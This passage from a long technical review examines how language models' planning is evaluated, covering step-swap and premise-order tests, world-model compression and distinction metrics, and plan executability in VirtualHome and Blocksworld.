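| No | Yes | 0–19% |
| No | No | 0–19% |

At least six in ten of the changed answers therefore went from wrong to right under the benchmark's scoring. GPT-4o's accuracy on independent pairs rose from 19% in the original recipes to somewhere between 33% and 71% in the rearranged ones.

That counts against the idea that GPT-4o went by position alone, since the positions in the question had not changed, so it must have used something about the steps themselves. Three explanations would each produce a yes followed by a no. GPT-4o may have memorized the usual order of such recipes, or it may have wrongly treated the later step as dependent on the earlier one. It may also have interpreted "must" loosely, as asking whether to follow the printed order, which is sensible for a normal recipe but not for a scrambled one.

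Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) later drew a stronger conclusion from the swap result. In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners*, they cite it as showing that reordering independent actions "incorrectly alters the model's response". They take this as a sign that the structure of the input heavily influences a model's planning, and that planning with LLMs is partly a matter of language processing. GPT-4o's answers were sensitive to the rearrangement, whereas a model that correctly identified which steps were independent would have answered no throughout. But "incorrectly" does not describe most of the changes, and the models were answering questions about recipes somebody else had written, so the experiment did not test whether a swap would change how they plan.

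OCC also doesn't rise reliably with accuracy. The five worked examples that greatly raised GPT-4o's F1 lowered its OCC slightly, from 48% to 46%. Llama 3 8B had the highest OCC of the nine models but tied for the lowest F1. The share of pairs where the model answers no both times would be a more useful score, because neither a bias towards yes nor a tendency to follow step numbers could raise it.

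### Exchanges that break the plan

Swapping distant steps can break a plan even when they are independent, and a better score would not solve this problem.

In the two-truck plan L1 D1 U1 L2 D2 U2, loading package 1 (L1) and driving truck 2 (D2) don't affect each other, yet swapping them makes four of the six actions impossible. The new plan is D2 D1 U1 L2 L1 U2, in which both trucks leave the depot empty. U1 fails because package 1 is not in truck 1, L2 and L1 fail because the trucks have already left, and U2 fails because package 2 was never loaded.

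That plan contains nine independent pairs, one for each combination of a truck 1 action and a truck 2 action, and eight of the nine exchanges break it. Only U1 and L2, which are adjacent, can be swapped safely. In the interleaved plan L1 L2 D1 D2 U1 U2, five of the nine exchanges work, and they are the five between adjacent actions.

CaT-Bench does not limit how far apart the swapped steps can be. Of the 2,840 questions in its main set, 1,584 concern steps more than three places apart, so many of the swaps probably move a step after others that need it. The resulting text may no longer describe a workable recipe. A scrambled recipe makes it harder to work out what each step means, because readers rely on the surrounding steps, even though the printed order does not change whether one step needs another.

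Recipes are especially vulnerable to reordering because they leave so much out. "Place 5cm apart on an ungreased baking tray" doesn't say what to place, so the reader has to infer it from the previous step. In the rearranged shortcake recipe, the previous step is about beating cream. Moving one step can therefore change the meaning of another that stays where it was. This cannot happen in a PDDL plan because every action names its objects.

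### The cream and the sugar

The doubtful label in the shortcake example also matters here, because the sugar probably goes into the cream. In Taste of Home's *Strawberry Lemon Shortcake*, a nearly identical recipe, the cook beats the cream until it begins to thicken, then adds sugar and beats until soft peaks form, with no other steps in between.

The steps in the published example are also in an odd order. The cook divides the dough in half (step 6), adds sugar and beats to stiff peaks (step 7), and places something on a baking tray (step 8). Only after baking and cooling the cakes and beating the cream (step 12) does the cook pat "each half" into a circle (step 13). The order makes sense if steps 7 and 13 are exchanged, because the cook then shapes the halves before baking them and adds the sugar to the beaten cream. The supposed original therefore looks as if somebody had already exchanged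 two steps, although a mistake in the source recipe could have had the same effect.

If the sugar does go into the cream, the expected answers are wrong. In the first version, the question is whether beating the cream until it thickens must come after adding sugar and beating to stiff peaks. The answer is no, because the first beating comes before the sugar is added. In the second version, the question is whether adding the sugar and beating to stiff peaks must come after the first beating, and the answer is yes. A model that answered both questions correctly would lose credit on OCC, while one that answered no both times would gain it.

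One bad example doesn't show that the labels are wrong in general, but such errors can lower a model's OCC even when its answers are correct. Suppose two steps in a recipe are labelled independent, but the later one really needs the earlier one. The correct answers are then yes in the normal order and no after the swap, which is the pattern GPT-4o produced for at least a third of the questions. Bad labels are unlikely to explain all of those cases, since a third of the independent pairs would have to be mislabelled. But without an estimate of how many labels are wrong, it's unclear how much of GPT-4o's low OCC comes from its own mistakes.

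### Swapping two steps on their own

The MATEO test by Roccabruna and colleagues avoids some of these problems because it presents two steps without the rest of the recipe, so swapping them cannot break a plan.

The order in which the two steps were presented still affected the answers. On independent pairs, where the answer should be "in parallel" whichever step comes first, Qwen2.5-VL-72B was consistent 75% of the time and InternVL3.5-38B 68%. On dependent pairs, where "before" should become "after", they were consistent 69% and 73% of the time. The smaller InternVL3.5-8B was consistent on only 34% of dependent pairs with its best prompt, but on 76% after training on the task. These open models always chose the likeliest next token, so sampling noise cannot explain the changes. This is cleaner evidence of order sensitivity than OCC, because just swapping the same two steps changed the answer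 for a quarter or more of the independent pairs.

Some of the wording still hints at the original order. One example step reads "Then add carrots", which suggests that another step came before it. The more detailed instructions tell the model to ignore such words when it sees the steps' text. Removing the surrounding recipe also removes information that a model may need to understand a step. With internal reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.62 with the text alone, 0.71 with the photographs alone and 0.74 with both, which suggests that the text often leaves out something the photograph shows.

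### Designing a cleaner test

A formal domain would solve the labelling problem, because a program can read each action's preconditions and effects and apply the definition of independence. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a closely related routine that analyses the preconditions and effects in a plan, finds actions in the wrong order and makes the smallest swap that corrects it. The routine takes milliseconds and doesn't use a language model.

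A cleaner step-swap test could then work as follows:

1. Take the first few actions of a valid plan and find two neighbours that are independent.
2. Exchange them, and simulate both versions to confirm that they lead to the same state. The simulation that Armony and colleagues build on VAL would do for this.
3. Give the model the domain, the starting state, the goal and one of the two versions, and ask it to finish the plan. Do the same with the other version in a separate conversation.
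4. Run both continuations from the shared state and record whether each one reaches the goal.

In the two-truck example, one model run could start with L1 L2 and the other with L2 L1. Both orders leave the trucks loaded at the depot, so the same six endings, each four actions long, are valid after either.

This design tests how a model uses a plan rather than its statements about the plan. Swapping two neighbouring independent steps guarantees that the rearranged plan still works. The test also doesn't depend on the word "must". The scoring still needs care, for three reasons.

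The continuations do not have to be identical. A model might drive truck 1 first after L1 L2 and truck 2 first after L2 L1, perhaps because it copies the order it has just seen. This surface pattern is harmless because both continuations are valid. The model fails if its continuation is valid after one version but impossible after the other, for example because it tries to load package 1 a second time.

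The two versions can also produce different results by chance. Suppose a model completes the plan correctly 90% of the time regardless of order, and its failures are random. It will succeed on one version and fail on the other in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs. The same rate would appear if the model received the identical version twice, so the test should include such repeats, and only disagreement above that rate would count as an effect of order.

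Finally, a model could pass by ignoring the first actions. If it always wrote D1 U1 D2 U2, it would be right after both L1 L2 and L2 L1. The test therefore also needs pairs that look similar but lead to different states, such as L1 L2 and L1 D1. After L1 D1, truck 1 has already left the depot, so no four-action ending is valid after both sequences. A model that keeps track of the state should give equivalent endings after L1 L2 and L2 L1, but different endings after L1 L2 and L1 D1.

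*Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that some sensitivity to order is built into language models. A model acts on a written history, and two histories that justify the same beliefs about the world are still different text, so the model will generally assign different probabilities to what comes next. This is a good reason not to require identical probabilities, and Højer's small tolerance ε allows for some difference. But the argument doesn't establish how large the difference is or whether it matters. A fall in the probability of D1 from 60% to 58% doesn't matter when D2 is equally valid, but a shift of 20 points towards an impossible action would ruin many plans.

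Failures would help to distinguish the two explanations of a correct plan. A model that tracks the state but occasionally slips should fail about equally often after either order, whereas a model that relies on familiar sequences should fail more often after the less familiar one. Models that are allowed to reason in writing would have to be tested separately from models that must answer at once, because writing down the state after each action could remove an order effect that would otherwise appear.

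No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this exact test on language models. The closest work compares action sequences more broadly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* bases its measures on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory, which implies that two sequences can count as reaching the same state if exactly the same continuations are allowed after both. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to chess by comparing the sets of valid continuations after different sequences of moves.

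Such swaps could also extend the search for invalid predictions in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. Swapping two adjacent independent actions leaves the set of valid next actions unchanged, so each swap would supply a second test case with the same correct answers. However, the models in that work learn only from sequences of actions and have to infer the rules. A PDDL file gives a language model the rules, so a failure would more likely come from misapplying them than from never having learned them.

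## Reordering the description and reaching one state by two routes

Two actions can be swapped only if neither affects the other, but the facts in a planning task can be listed in any order. The two-truck task has four starting facts and two goal facts, so a task file could list them in 4! × 2! = 48 ways. All 48 files describe the same task, and a model that derives its plans from the facts should do about equally well on each.

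### Premises in and out of order

*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind on logic problems. Each problem lists facts, such as "Alice is duve", and rules, such as "If duve, then dax", and the model must prove another fact from them. A rule works like an action that requires its "if" part, adds its "then" part and deletes nothing, so a proof is much like a plan.

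The researchers generated 200 problems for each proof length from 4 to 12 rules. They listed the rules in the order the proof uses them, in the exact reverse, and in three intermediate orders with different degrees of shuffling. They also mixed in 0, 5 or 10 irrelevant rules, which gave 27,000 variants in all. A proof counted as correct only if every step was valid. The table shows the results for 12-rule proofs with no irrelevant rules added.

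| Model | Proof order | Shuffled (average) | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.5% | 80.8% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

PaLM 2-L's accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points when the rules were listed in the reverse of proof order. The two weaker models fell from over 65% to below 25% on some shorter proofs. Adding irrelevant rules made the effect larger. With five of them, GPT-4 Turbo fell from 80.5% to 49.5% when the researchers shuffled the rules but left about three quarters of the pairs in proof order.

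The effect came from the order of the rules, not their position in the text. When Chen and colleagues moved the relevant rules together to the beginning, middle or end of a problem, PaLM 2-L's accuracy changed by only a few points. Distance from the proof order doesn't fully explain the effect, since GPT-4 Turbo generally did better with reversed rules than with shuffled ones. The researchers point out that a reversed list suits a proof that works backwards from the conclusion.

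The models' mistakes are more informative than the size of the drop. PaLM 2-L made up a fact in 8.5% of its answers when the rules were listed in proof order and in 30% when they were reversed. According to Chen and colleagues, models tend to apply rules in the order they are listed, and may invent a fact when the next rule needs one they have not yet proved. The equivalent mistake in planning is carrying out an action before its preconditions hold.

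The same team also reordered the sentences of 220 grade-school maths problems, keeping the question last. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. These drops probably overstate the effect of an ordinary reordering, because the annotators used a program that tried different orders until it found one that a model got wrong.

Sentence order also carries meaning in a story. In one reordered problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, spends half of the remaining bills after getting home, triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. The statement that he lost 10 bills on the way home comes only after these events. The correct answer is 240 bills, but a model that subtracted the lost bills at the end got 290. A hurried human reader could easily make the same mistake. The logic problems are clearer evidence because their rules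 do not describe events in time.

### Order effects in people

People also find some orders easier than others. Chen and colleagues cite Dekeyser and colleagues (2000), who found that people prefer premises in an order that lets them draw a conclusion as soon as they have read each one. They also cite Girotto and colleagues (1997), who found that people did better on arguments of the form "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" when "not Q" came first. Order made no significant difference for the easier form "if P then Q; P; so Q".

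Chen and colleagues conclude that models are much more sensitive to order than people are. Their logic problems use only the easier form, which supports the comparison, but they report no human results on those problems. Someone proving a conclusion from twelve nonsense rules in random order would have to search the whole list at every step, and would probably make more mistakes than with the rules in proof order. Order sensitivity alone therefore doesn't show that a model isn't reasoning. A model that is really deriving the conclusion could still overlook a rule in a long list, but it is harder to explain why it would invent a fact because the next listed rule requires it.

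*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the order of the premises significantly reduced the number of fallacies that most of the models committed, as it often does in people.

### Repeats on newer models

Newer results are mixed. In *RiddleBench* (2025), shuffling the clues lowered the accuracy of QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, from 42.5% to 35.8% on puzzles about family relationships and from 17.7% to 14.0% on seating puzzles. *RiddleBench* attributes these drops to brittle, sequential heuristics. But adding an irrelevant sentence to the family puzzles raised accuracy by 2.7 points, so changes of a few points may be partly noise.

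Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) come closer to the original comparison in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*. They asked reasoning models whether all the either-or statements in a list could be true together. In one family of puzzles, the statements either followed the chain of implications or were shuffled. Order still affected accuracy significantly, although shuffling helped in one family.

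Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that reordering had almost no effect. They described a line of people through statements like "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether one person was in front of another. Reshuffling the statements changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. But the original statements were already shuffled, so the experiment compared one random order with another. The question was also always about the two people at the ends of the line. If Amy is one of them, any statement that puts her in front of someone shows that she is first, so a model could answer without following the chain.

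Rewording lowered scores more than reordering did. Changing "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy" throughout reduced GPT-4.1's score by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's, with minimal reasoning, by a further 11.2.

More reasoning removed most of this sensitivity. Jiang and Zhai gave GPT-5.4 pairs of problems that differed in both order and wording, with lines of 4 to 1,024 people. It gave the same answer to both versions 79.2% of the time without reasoning and 99.4% of the time with high reasoning effort. With 2,048 people and high effort, it scored 94.0% on the original version but only 65.0% on the reworded one. The presentation also changed at that length, so length may not be the only cause.

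Training on shuffled examples improves accuracy without necessarily reducing order sensitivity. In *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025), researchers added problems with shuffled conditions to the training data of Llama 3 8B. Its average accuracy rose from 61.8% to 69.0% on shuffled test problems and from 62.9% to 70.7% on unshuffled ones, so the gap between them grew slightly. Shuffling the steps of the worked answers, however, narrowed the gap from 1.8 points to 1.1.

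### Why order matters to a transformer

LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network that receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A set of facts has no order, but the text given to the model must list them in some order. Most transformers attach information about position to each token, so the model computes somewhat different numbers for "truck 1 is at the depot" when it is the first fact than when it is the fourth.

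Most LLMs also have a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. If package 1 comes before truck 1 in the list, the model processes the package's location without access to the truck's, and vice versa.

Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* that a simplified transformer with a causal mask cannot, in general, restore a shuffled list to its original order, however many layers it has. The model is given the shuffled list and a description of how it was shuffled. Restoring the order requires moving at least one item from a later position to an earlier one, which the mask prevents. Two layers are enough if the mask is removed, or if the list is followed by blank tokens that serve as working space.

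Alur and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may help models partly by providing such space, regardless of its content. The GPT-5.4 results fit this idea, but the model's reasoning presumably also contained useful intermediate steps. The proof doesn't imply that a real LLM's answers must depend on the order of the facts. It leaves out important parts of the network, and an LLM writes its answer after the whole task description, where it can draw on every fact.

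### Shuffled facts and text embeddings

In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the order of facts can affect a model's embedding of a planning state. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. The researchers took 256 states from each of three planning domains and shuffled the facts in each state four times. They compared how far the embedding moved after a shuffle with how far it moved after an actual action, measuring distance as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings.

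| Domain | Movement from shuffling ÷ movement from an action |
|---|---|
| Ferry | 1.06 |
| Goldminer | 1.16 |
| Logistics | 1.18 |
| Mean | 1.13 |

Shuffling the facts leaves the state unchanged, but it moved the embedding slightly further than an action did. Both movements were tiny, with an average cosine above 0.996 in every case, largely because each text also contained the same description of the problem and goal. The larger movement from shuffling is not very surprising, since an action changes only a few facts while a shuffle can move nearly all of them.

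BGE-M3, the model measured here, turns text into embeddings and does not write plans, so the finding applies to systems that store states as embeddings, not to how well an LLM plans. Shlomi and colleagues built one such system, in which a small network predicts the embedding of the next state. On new problems from the three domains, the network's five best guesses out of 128 candidates included the correct state 54.9% of the time with BGE-M3. With counts of short character strings, which barely depend on the order of the facts, they included it 79.4% of the time. Order may not be the main reason for the difference, because a single changed fact also shows up much more clearly in these counts than in an embedding of the whole text.

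Order-sensitive representations don't have to produce order-sensitive answers either. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 small models lists of equations such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, and asked for values such as G(F(3)). Each list was presented in 50 orders. Models that answered more accurately also represented the orders more distinctly, with rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.86, though the weakest correlation was not statistically significant after controlling for model size.

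### A planner without numbered facts

Another approach is to build a transformer whose output does not depend on the order of the facts in its input. Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp (2025) did this in *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning*, using a small model they trained from scratch on planning tasks. They compared it with PlanGPT, an earlier transformer planner that attaches a learned position to every token. PlanGPT sorts the facts before processing them, which removes the arbitrary order but still lets the model associate particular facts with particular positions. In a larger task, the same facts may appear in positions that did not occur in training.

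The new planner has an encoder that reads the task and a decoder that writes the plan. The encoder has no positional information or causal mask, so reordering the facts only reorders its outputs in the same way. The 48 versions of the two-truck task would therefore give the decoder the same information.

This requires encoding facts differently. PlanGPT splits "package 1 is in truck 1" into separate tokens for the relation and the two objects, so without positions it could not determine which object is inside the other. Fritzsche and colleagues therefore combine the relation and its objects, in a fixed order, into a single token. They also use a separate set of relations for goal facts, so the model can distinguish the goal from the starting state without positions. The order of the actions in the plan still matters, and the decoder can recover it because each new token draws only on earlier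 ones.

The next table shows the share of solved tasks, counting only tasks clearly larger than those used in training. "Unaided" means that the model wrote the plan without help. "Best result with help" is the highest score when a program prevented impossible actions and, in some cases, also updated the state for the model after each step.

| Domain | PlanGPT unaided | New planner unaided | PlanGPT, best result with help | New planner, best result with help |
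|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0% | 7% | 0% | 13% |
| Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Visitall (an agent visits every cell of a grid) | 0% | 0% | 2% | 64% |
| Logistics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The new planner made large gains in Gripper and Visitall with only 16 million parameters, compared with PlanGPT's 117 million. But it needed outside help to achieve those gains, which suggests that it had not learned to track the state reliably on its own. It solved none of the larger tasks in Logistics, the domain most like the two-truck example.

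The improvement also cannot be attributed only to removing positional information, because Fritzsche and colleagues changed the architecture in several ways at once and trained the model to treat tasks alike if they differ only in object names. Without positional information in the encoder, the order of the facts cannot make a difference, but the model may still not understand them.

### Two routes to one state

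The tests so far change how a task is described, but *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* changes the actions that led to the current state. Like the step-swap test, it relies on the fact that sequences ending in the same state allow the same continuations. The step-swap test compares only a single answer or ending, whereas this test compares everything the model would allow next.

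A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every token in it more than a minimum probability, set at 1% in the main experiments. Let A(s) be all the continuations that the model accepts after sequence s, and let V(q) be all those that are really possible from state q. For sequences s₁ and s₂ that lead to states q₁ and q₂, the test looks for the shortest continuations that separate them:

- The true boundary B contains the continuations that are possible from q₁ but not from q₂, and that stay possible from both until the last step.
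- The model's boundary B′ contains the continuations that the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂, and that it accepts after both until the last step.

Two scores compare these boundaries:

precision = |B′ ∩ (V(q₁) \ V(q₂))| / |B′|

recall = |B ∩ (A(s₁) \ A(s₂))| / |B|

Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

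**Compression** is precision when both sequences reach the same state. The same continuations are then valid after both, so the model scores 1 if it accepts the same continuations after each and 0 if it differs on even one. In the two-truck task, which has six actions, the same 18 continuations are possible after L1 L2 and after L2 L1, from the single action D1 to complete endings such as D1 D2 U1 U2. A model that accepts all 18 after L1 L2 but rejects one of them after L2 L1 scores 0 for the pair, even if it would write a valid plan both times.

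**Distinction** applies both scores to sequences that reach different states, such as L1 L2 and L1 D1. The true boundary has three members, D1, D2 D1 and D2 U2, which are possible after L1 L2 but not after L1 D1. After L1 D1, truck 1 has already left, which rules out D1 and D2 D1, and truck 2 is empty, which rules out D2 U2. D2 alone is possible after both sequences. If a model gets everything right except that it rejects D2 after L1 D1, its boundary is D1 and D2. Only D1 is a real difference, so the model's precision is 1/2. Its recall is 3/3 because it separates the two sequences on all three true members.

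Both metrics are necessary. A model that accepts every action at any time treats all states alike, so it gets a perfect compression score but a distinction recall of 0.

The researchers applied the metrics to small transformers trained on New York taxi routes or Othello games, and to LLMs solving puzzles about seating three people. The first column of results below gives the share of valid routes, valid games or correctly solved puzzles.

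| Model | Ordinary score | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, trained on shortest routes | 99% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, trained on random routes | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, trained on championship games | 100% | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, trained on synthetic games | 100% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, seating puzzles | 100% | 0.21 | not measured | 0.56 |
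| Qwen 1.5 110B, seating puzzles | 98% | 0.53 | not measured | 0.53 |

The ordinary scores are nearly identical, but the compression scores range from 0 to 0.98. The synthetic Othello model shows that a transformer can pass the test almost perfectly. Qwen had the best compression score, 0.53, of the eight LLMs, all from 2024 or earlier.

This is the strictest form of order test because it compares whole continuations, and a model fails on a single mismatch. The taxi model trained on random routes scored 100% on compression when the researchers compared only the next turn, and 50% when they compared full continuations. The 1% threshold makes the test stricter still, because the model fails a pair if the probability of a valid turn falls from 1.1% to 0.9%, a change that a driver following its most likely directions would never notice.

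The LLM version uses a different method because the researchers had no access to token probabilities. They gave a model two lists of clues that left the same seating arrangements possible, and asked after each list whether a further statement was allowed. The model could reason in writing, and it passed only if its answers matched for all five statements. A model that judged each statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, would pass only 37% of the time, or (0.9² + 0.1²)⁵. On the same assumption of independence, GPT-4's score of 0.21 would correspond to about 84% accuracy per statement. That is poor for such small puzzles, but either scattered mistakes or the lack of a coherent account of the state could explain it.

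Failing the test matters most when something interrupts the plan. The researchers forced random detours on the taxi models by giving each turn a fixed probability of being replaced with another valid one. At a probability of 1%, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-route model produced valid routes essentially every time at 10%, even though it had failed the compression test for half the states. The championship Othello model broke down under detours, while the synthetic one did not. In these experiments, the models that could tell different states apart coped with detours. Failing to recognise that two routes led to the same state did much less harm.

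## Executability: can every step be carried out?

The taxi experiments measured how many routes contained only possible turns. Researchers test language models' plans the same way, by running each plan in a simulator and recording whether any step is impossible. This tests the plan itself rather than the model's answers about it. But whether a plan passes can depend on factors that have little to do with reasoning.

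### From text to verdict

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, set out the usual procedure as three checks. Each line of the model's output has to parse as an action, with a known name and the right number of objects. The other two checks are the same as VAL's, first on each action's preconditions and then on the goal. For the two-truck task, the possible verdicts look like this:

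| Model's output | Verdict |
|---|---|
| L1 D1 U1, then "load package 3 into truck 2" | Malformed, since there is no package 3 |
| D1 L1 U1 L2 D2 U2 | Unmet precondition, since truck 1 leaves before L1 |
| L1 D1 U1 | Executable, but package 2 never reaches the airport |
| L2 L1 D1 D2 U2 U1 | Valid |

The executability rate (ER) is the share of plans that pass the first two checks, and the success rate (SR) is the share that pass all three. ER minus SR is therefore the share of plans that can be carried out but do not reach the goal.

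A malformed action is weak evidence about whether the model knows the preconditions, because the model may have written "put package 1 on the truck" where the simulator expects "load". The number of plans counted as malformed also depends on the program that reads them. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) uses a program that looks for formally written actions and, if it finds none, tries to convert short instructions into them. A stricter program would give the same model a lower score.

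Unmet preconditions can hide other mistakes. The plan D1 L1 U1 fails at its second action, so it counts only as a precondition failure, even though it also ignores package 2 and could not have reached the goal. The number of plans listed as "goal not reached" is therefore a minimum.

ER also does not distinguish between a plan with one impossible step in sixty and a plan in which every step is impossible. Armony and colleagues criticise it for overlooking the quality of individual actions, which measures such as the last executable action (LEA) are meant to capture. A plan with no actions is executable by definition, because it contains no impossible ones.

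### Household plans from GPT-2 and GPT-3

*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) tested executability in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 kinds of action, such as walking, opening and grabbing. The prompt contained one example task with its plan, then the name of a new task, such as "watch TV". The researchers ran plans for 88 tasks in seven simulated homes. A plan counted as executable if the simulator could parse it and every precondition held, such as the fridge being open before someone takes milk from it. Tasks such as "watch TV" have no formally defined goal, so ten people judged whether each plan would complete its task.

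| Planner | Executable | Judged correct | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 39.4% | 29.3% | 4.2 |
| Codex (12 billion) | 18.1% | 64.9% | 7.2 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 7.8% | 77.9% | 9.7 |
| Codex, steps mapped to permitted actions | 78.6% | 54.9% | 7.1 |
| GPT-3, steps mapped to permitted actions | 73.1% | 66.1% | 7.4 |
| Humans | 100% | 70.1% | 9.7 |

GPT-2 scores higher on executability than a model more than a hundred times its size. But when Huang, Abbeel and colleagues read the smaller models' executable plans, they found that most repeated the example from the prompt instead of addressing the new task. The example already works in the simulator, so a copy of it usually works too.

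GPT-2's plans were also less than half as long as GPT-3's, so they had fewer steps that could fail. If every step in a model's plans had the same chance of being executable, independently of the others, the table would imply a chance of about 80% per step for GPT-2, 79% for Codex and 77% for GPT-3. This rough calculation ignores the copying, but it shows that differences in length alone could produce most of the ranking.

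The researchers then raised executability with three changes. A second language model compared each step with the 47,522 steps that VirtualHome permits and substituted the one closest in meaning, so "open TV" could become "switch on TV". The planning model saw each substitution before writing its next step. The researchers also chose the prompt's example to be as similar as possible to the new task, such as shaving for a task about applying lotion. Codex's executability rose from 18% to 79% with almost no change in the length of its plans, so shorter plans do not explain the gain.

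Without the substitutions, executability fell back to 31% for Codex and 36% for GPT-3, a larger drop than from removing either of the other two changes. Many of the original failures were therefore probably malformed steps. But when GPT-3 generated its whole plan before the substitutions, only 40% of its plans were executable, even though every step was now on the permitted list. A permitted step can still fail if its preconditions don't hold or the home lacks the object, so wording was not the only problem. The figure rose to 73% when GPT-3 received each substitution before generating the next step.

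The similar examples added 28 percentage points for Codex and 12 for GPT-3. Some of that gain may come from copying, which is more useful when a model can reuse long parts of a working plan for a related task.

The mapped plans were more executable but less often judged correct. The second model did poorly on compound instructions such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", and some plans stopped early because VirtualHome had no suitable action. The human planners were also limited to the simulator's fixed list of actions, which helps explain why the raters preferred GPT-3's free-form plans to theirs.

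The models received no description of the home or list of preconditions, so their plans relied on assumptions about what was in each room and which actions the simulator would accept. The study therefore tested general knowledge of households more than the ability to derive a plan from stated rules.

### GPT-4 and the relaxed checks

Valmeekam and colleagues' prompts did describe each action's preconditions and effects, along with the initial state and the goal, and VAL checked the resulting plans. Their abstract presents the 12% figure for GPT-4 as its ability to write "executable plans", but the figure counts only plans that also reached the goal. It is therefore a success rate, and GPT-4's executability rate was at least as high.

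The average also combines very different results. GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld tasks (34%) and 28 of 200 Logistics tasks (14%) when given one worked example and the task in ordinary English. The other tasks in the average were versions of Blocksworld with the names changed, which GPT-4 rarely solved.

To find out what was wrong with the failed plans, Valmeekam and colleagues rechecked them under three more forgiving sets of rules. Under the first, actions add facts but never delete them, so a truck that drives from the depot to the harbour is then in both places. Under the second, actions have no preconditions, so every action can be carried out and has its usual effects. The third combines both changes. Planning programs use similar simplifications to estimate how far a state is from the goal.

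Four flawed plans for the two-truck task show what each check forgives:

| Plan | Deletions ignored | Preconditions ignored | Both ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 L1 U1 L2 D2 U2 (truck 1 leaves too early) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| U1 U2 (nothing loaded or driven) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| L1 D1 U1 L2 D2 U2, then reload package 1 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| L1 D1 U1 L2 D2 (package 2 never unloaded) | Fails | Fails | Fails |

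Even when both kinds of constraint were ignored, so that every action works and nothing is ever undone, about 39% of GPT-4's Blocksworld plans did not reach the goal. Under those rules, a goal fact can be missing at the end only if it was false at the start and no step makes it true, so reordering the steps could not fix these plans. In Blocksworld, this typically means that the plan never puts some block on the block where it belongs.

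Across the five ways of presenting Blocksworld to GPT-4, 27% of its plans were valid under the normal rules, so roughly a third must have failed under those rules but passed when both constraints were ignored. These plans had steps to produce every goal fact missing at the start, but at least one step had an unmet precondition or undid something the plan needed. GPT-4's Blocksworld failures were split fairly evenly between these plans and plans that left out a step the goal required, although many in the second group may have broken rules too.

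The relaxed checks reveal less about why the model made these mistakes. The model could have left out the last stacking step because it misread the goal, stopped too soon or reversed the names of two blocks. D1 L1 passes when deletions are ignored, but this doesn't establish that the model forgot driving moves the truck away from the depot. It might have known the effect and failed to use it, or never considered it.

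An impossible step in a plan is weak evidence by itself that the planner did not reason. Valmeekam and colleagues gave Blocksworld tasks to 147 people in three groups, one of which could see GPT-4's suggestions. Of the 36 people who failed, 35 wrote a plan containing an impossible step, but few would conclude that they had not reasoned about the blocks at all. In the group of 50 that provided the main human baseline, 39 succeeded, a much higher rate than GPT-4's.

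### Training models to write better plans

Further training on examples of the task, called fine-tuning, can raise executability considerably. In the VirtualHome study, fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 raised the share of executable plans from 26% to 66% and the share judged correct from 49% to 65%. In Blocksworld, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 tasks and their plans. It then solved 122 of the 600 test tasks, compared with 6 when it had only one example in its prompt.

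Such gains may come from learning the usual plans for one kind of task. Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky (2025) tested whether they carry over to other kinds in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*. They trained a language model to write complete plans without a planning program, compared several ways of improving it, and scored the plans separately for executability, validity and goal satisfaction. Fine-tuning alone was not enough for the model to plan well, especially on tasks unlike those in the training data.

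Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before or alongside its answer, mainly improved executability and produced only small gains in validity. Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky describe this as better local coherence, meaning that each action fits the situation before it but the whole plan may not lead to the goal.

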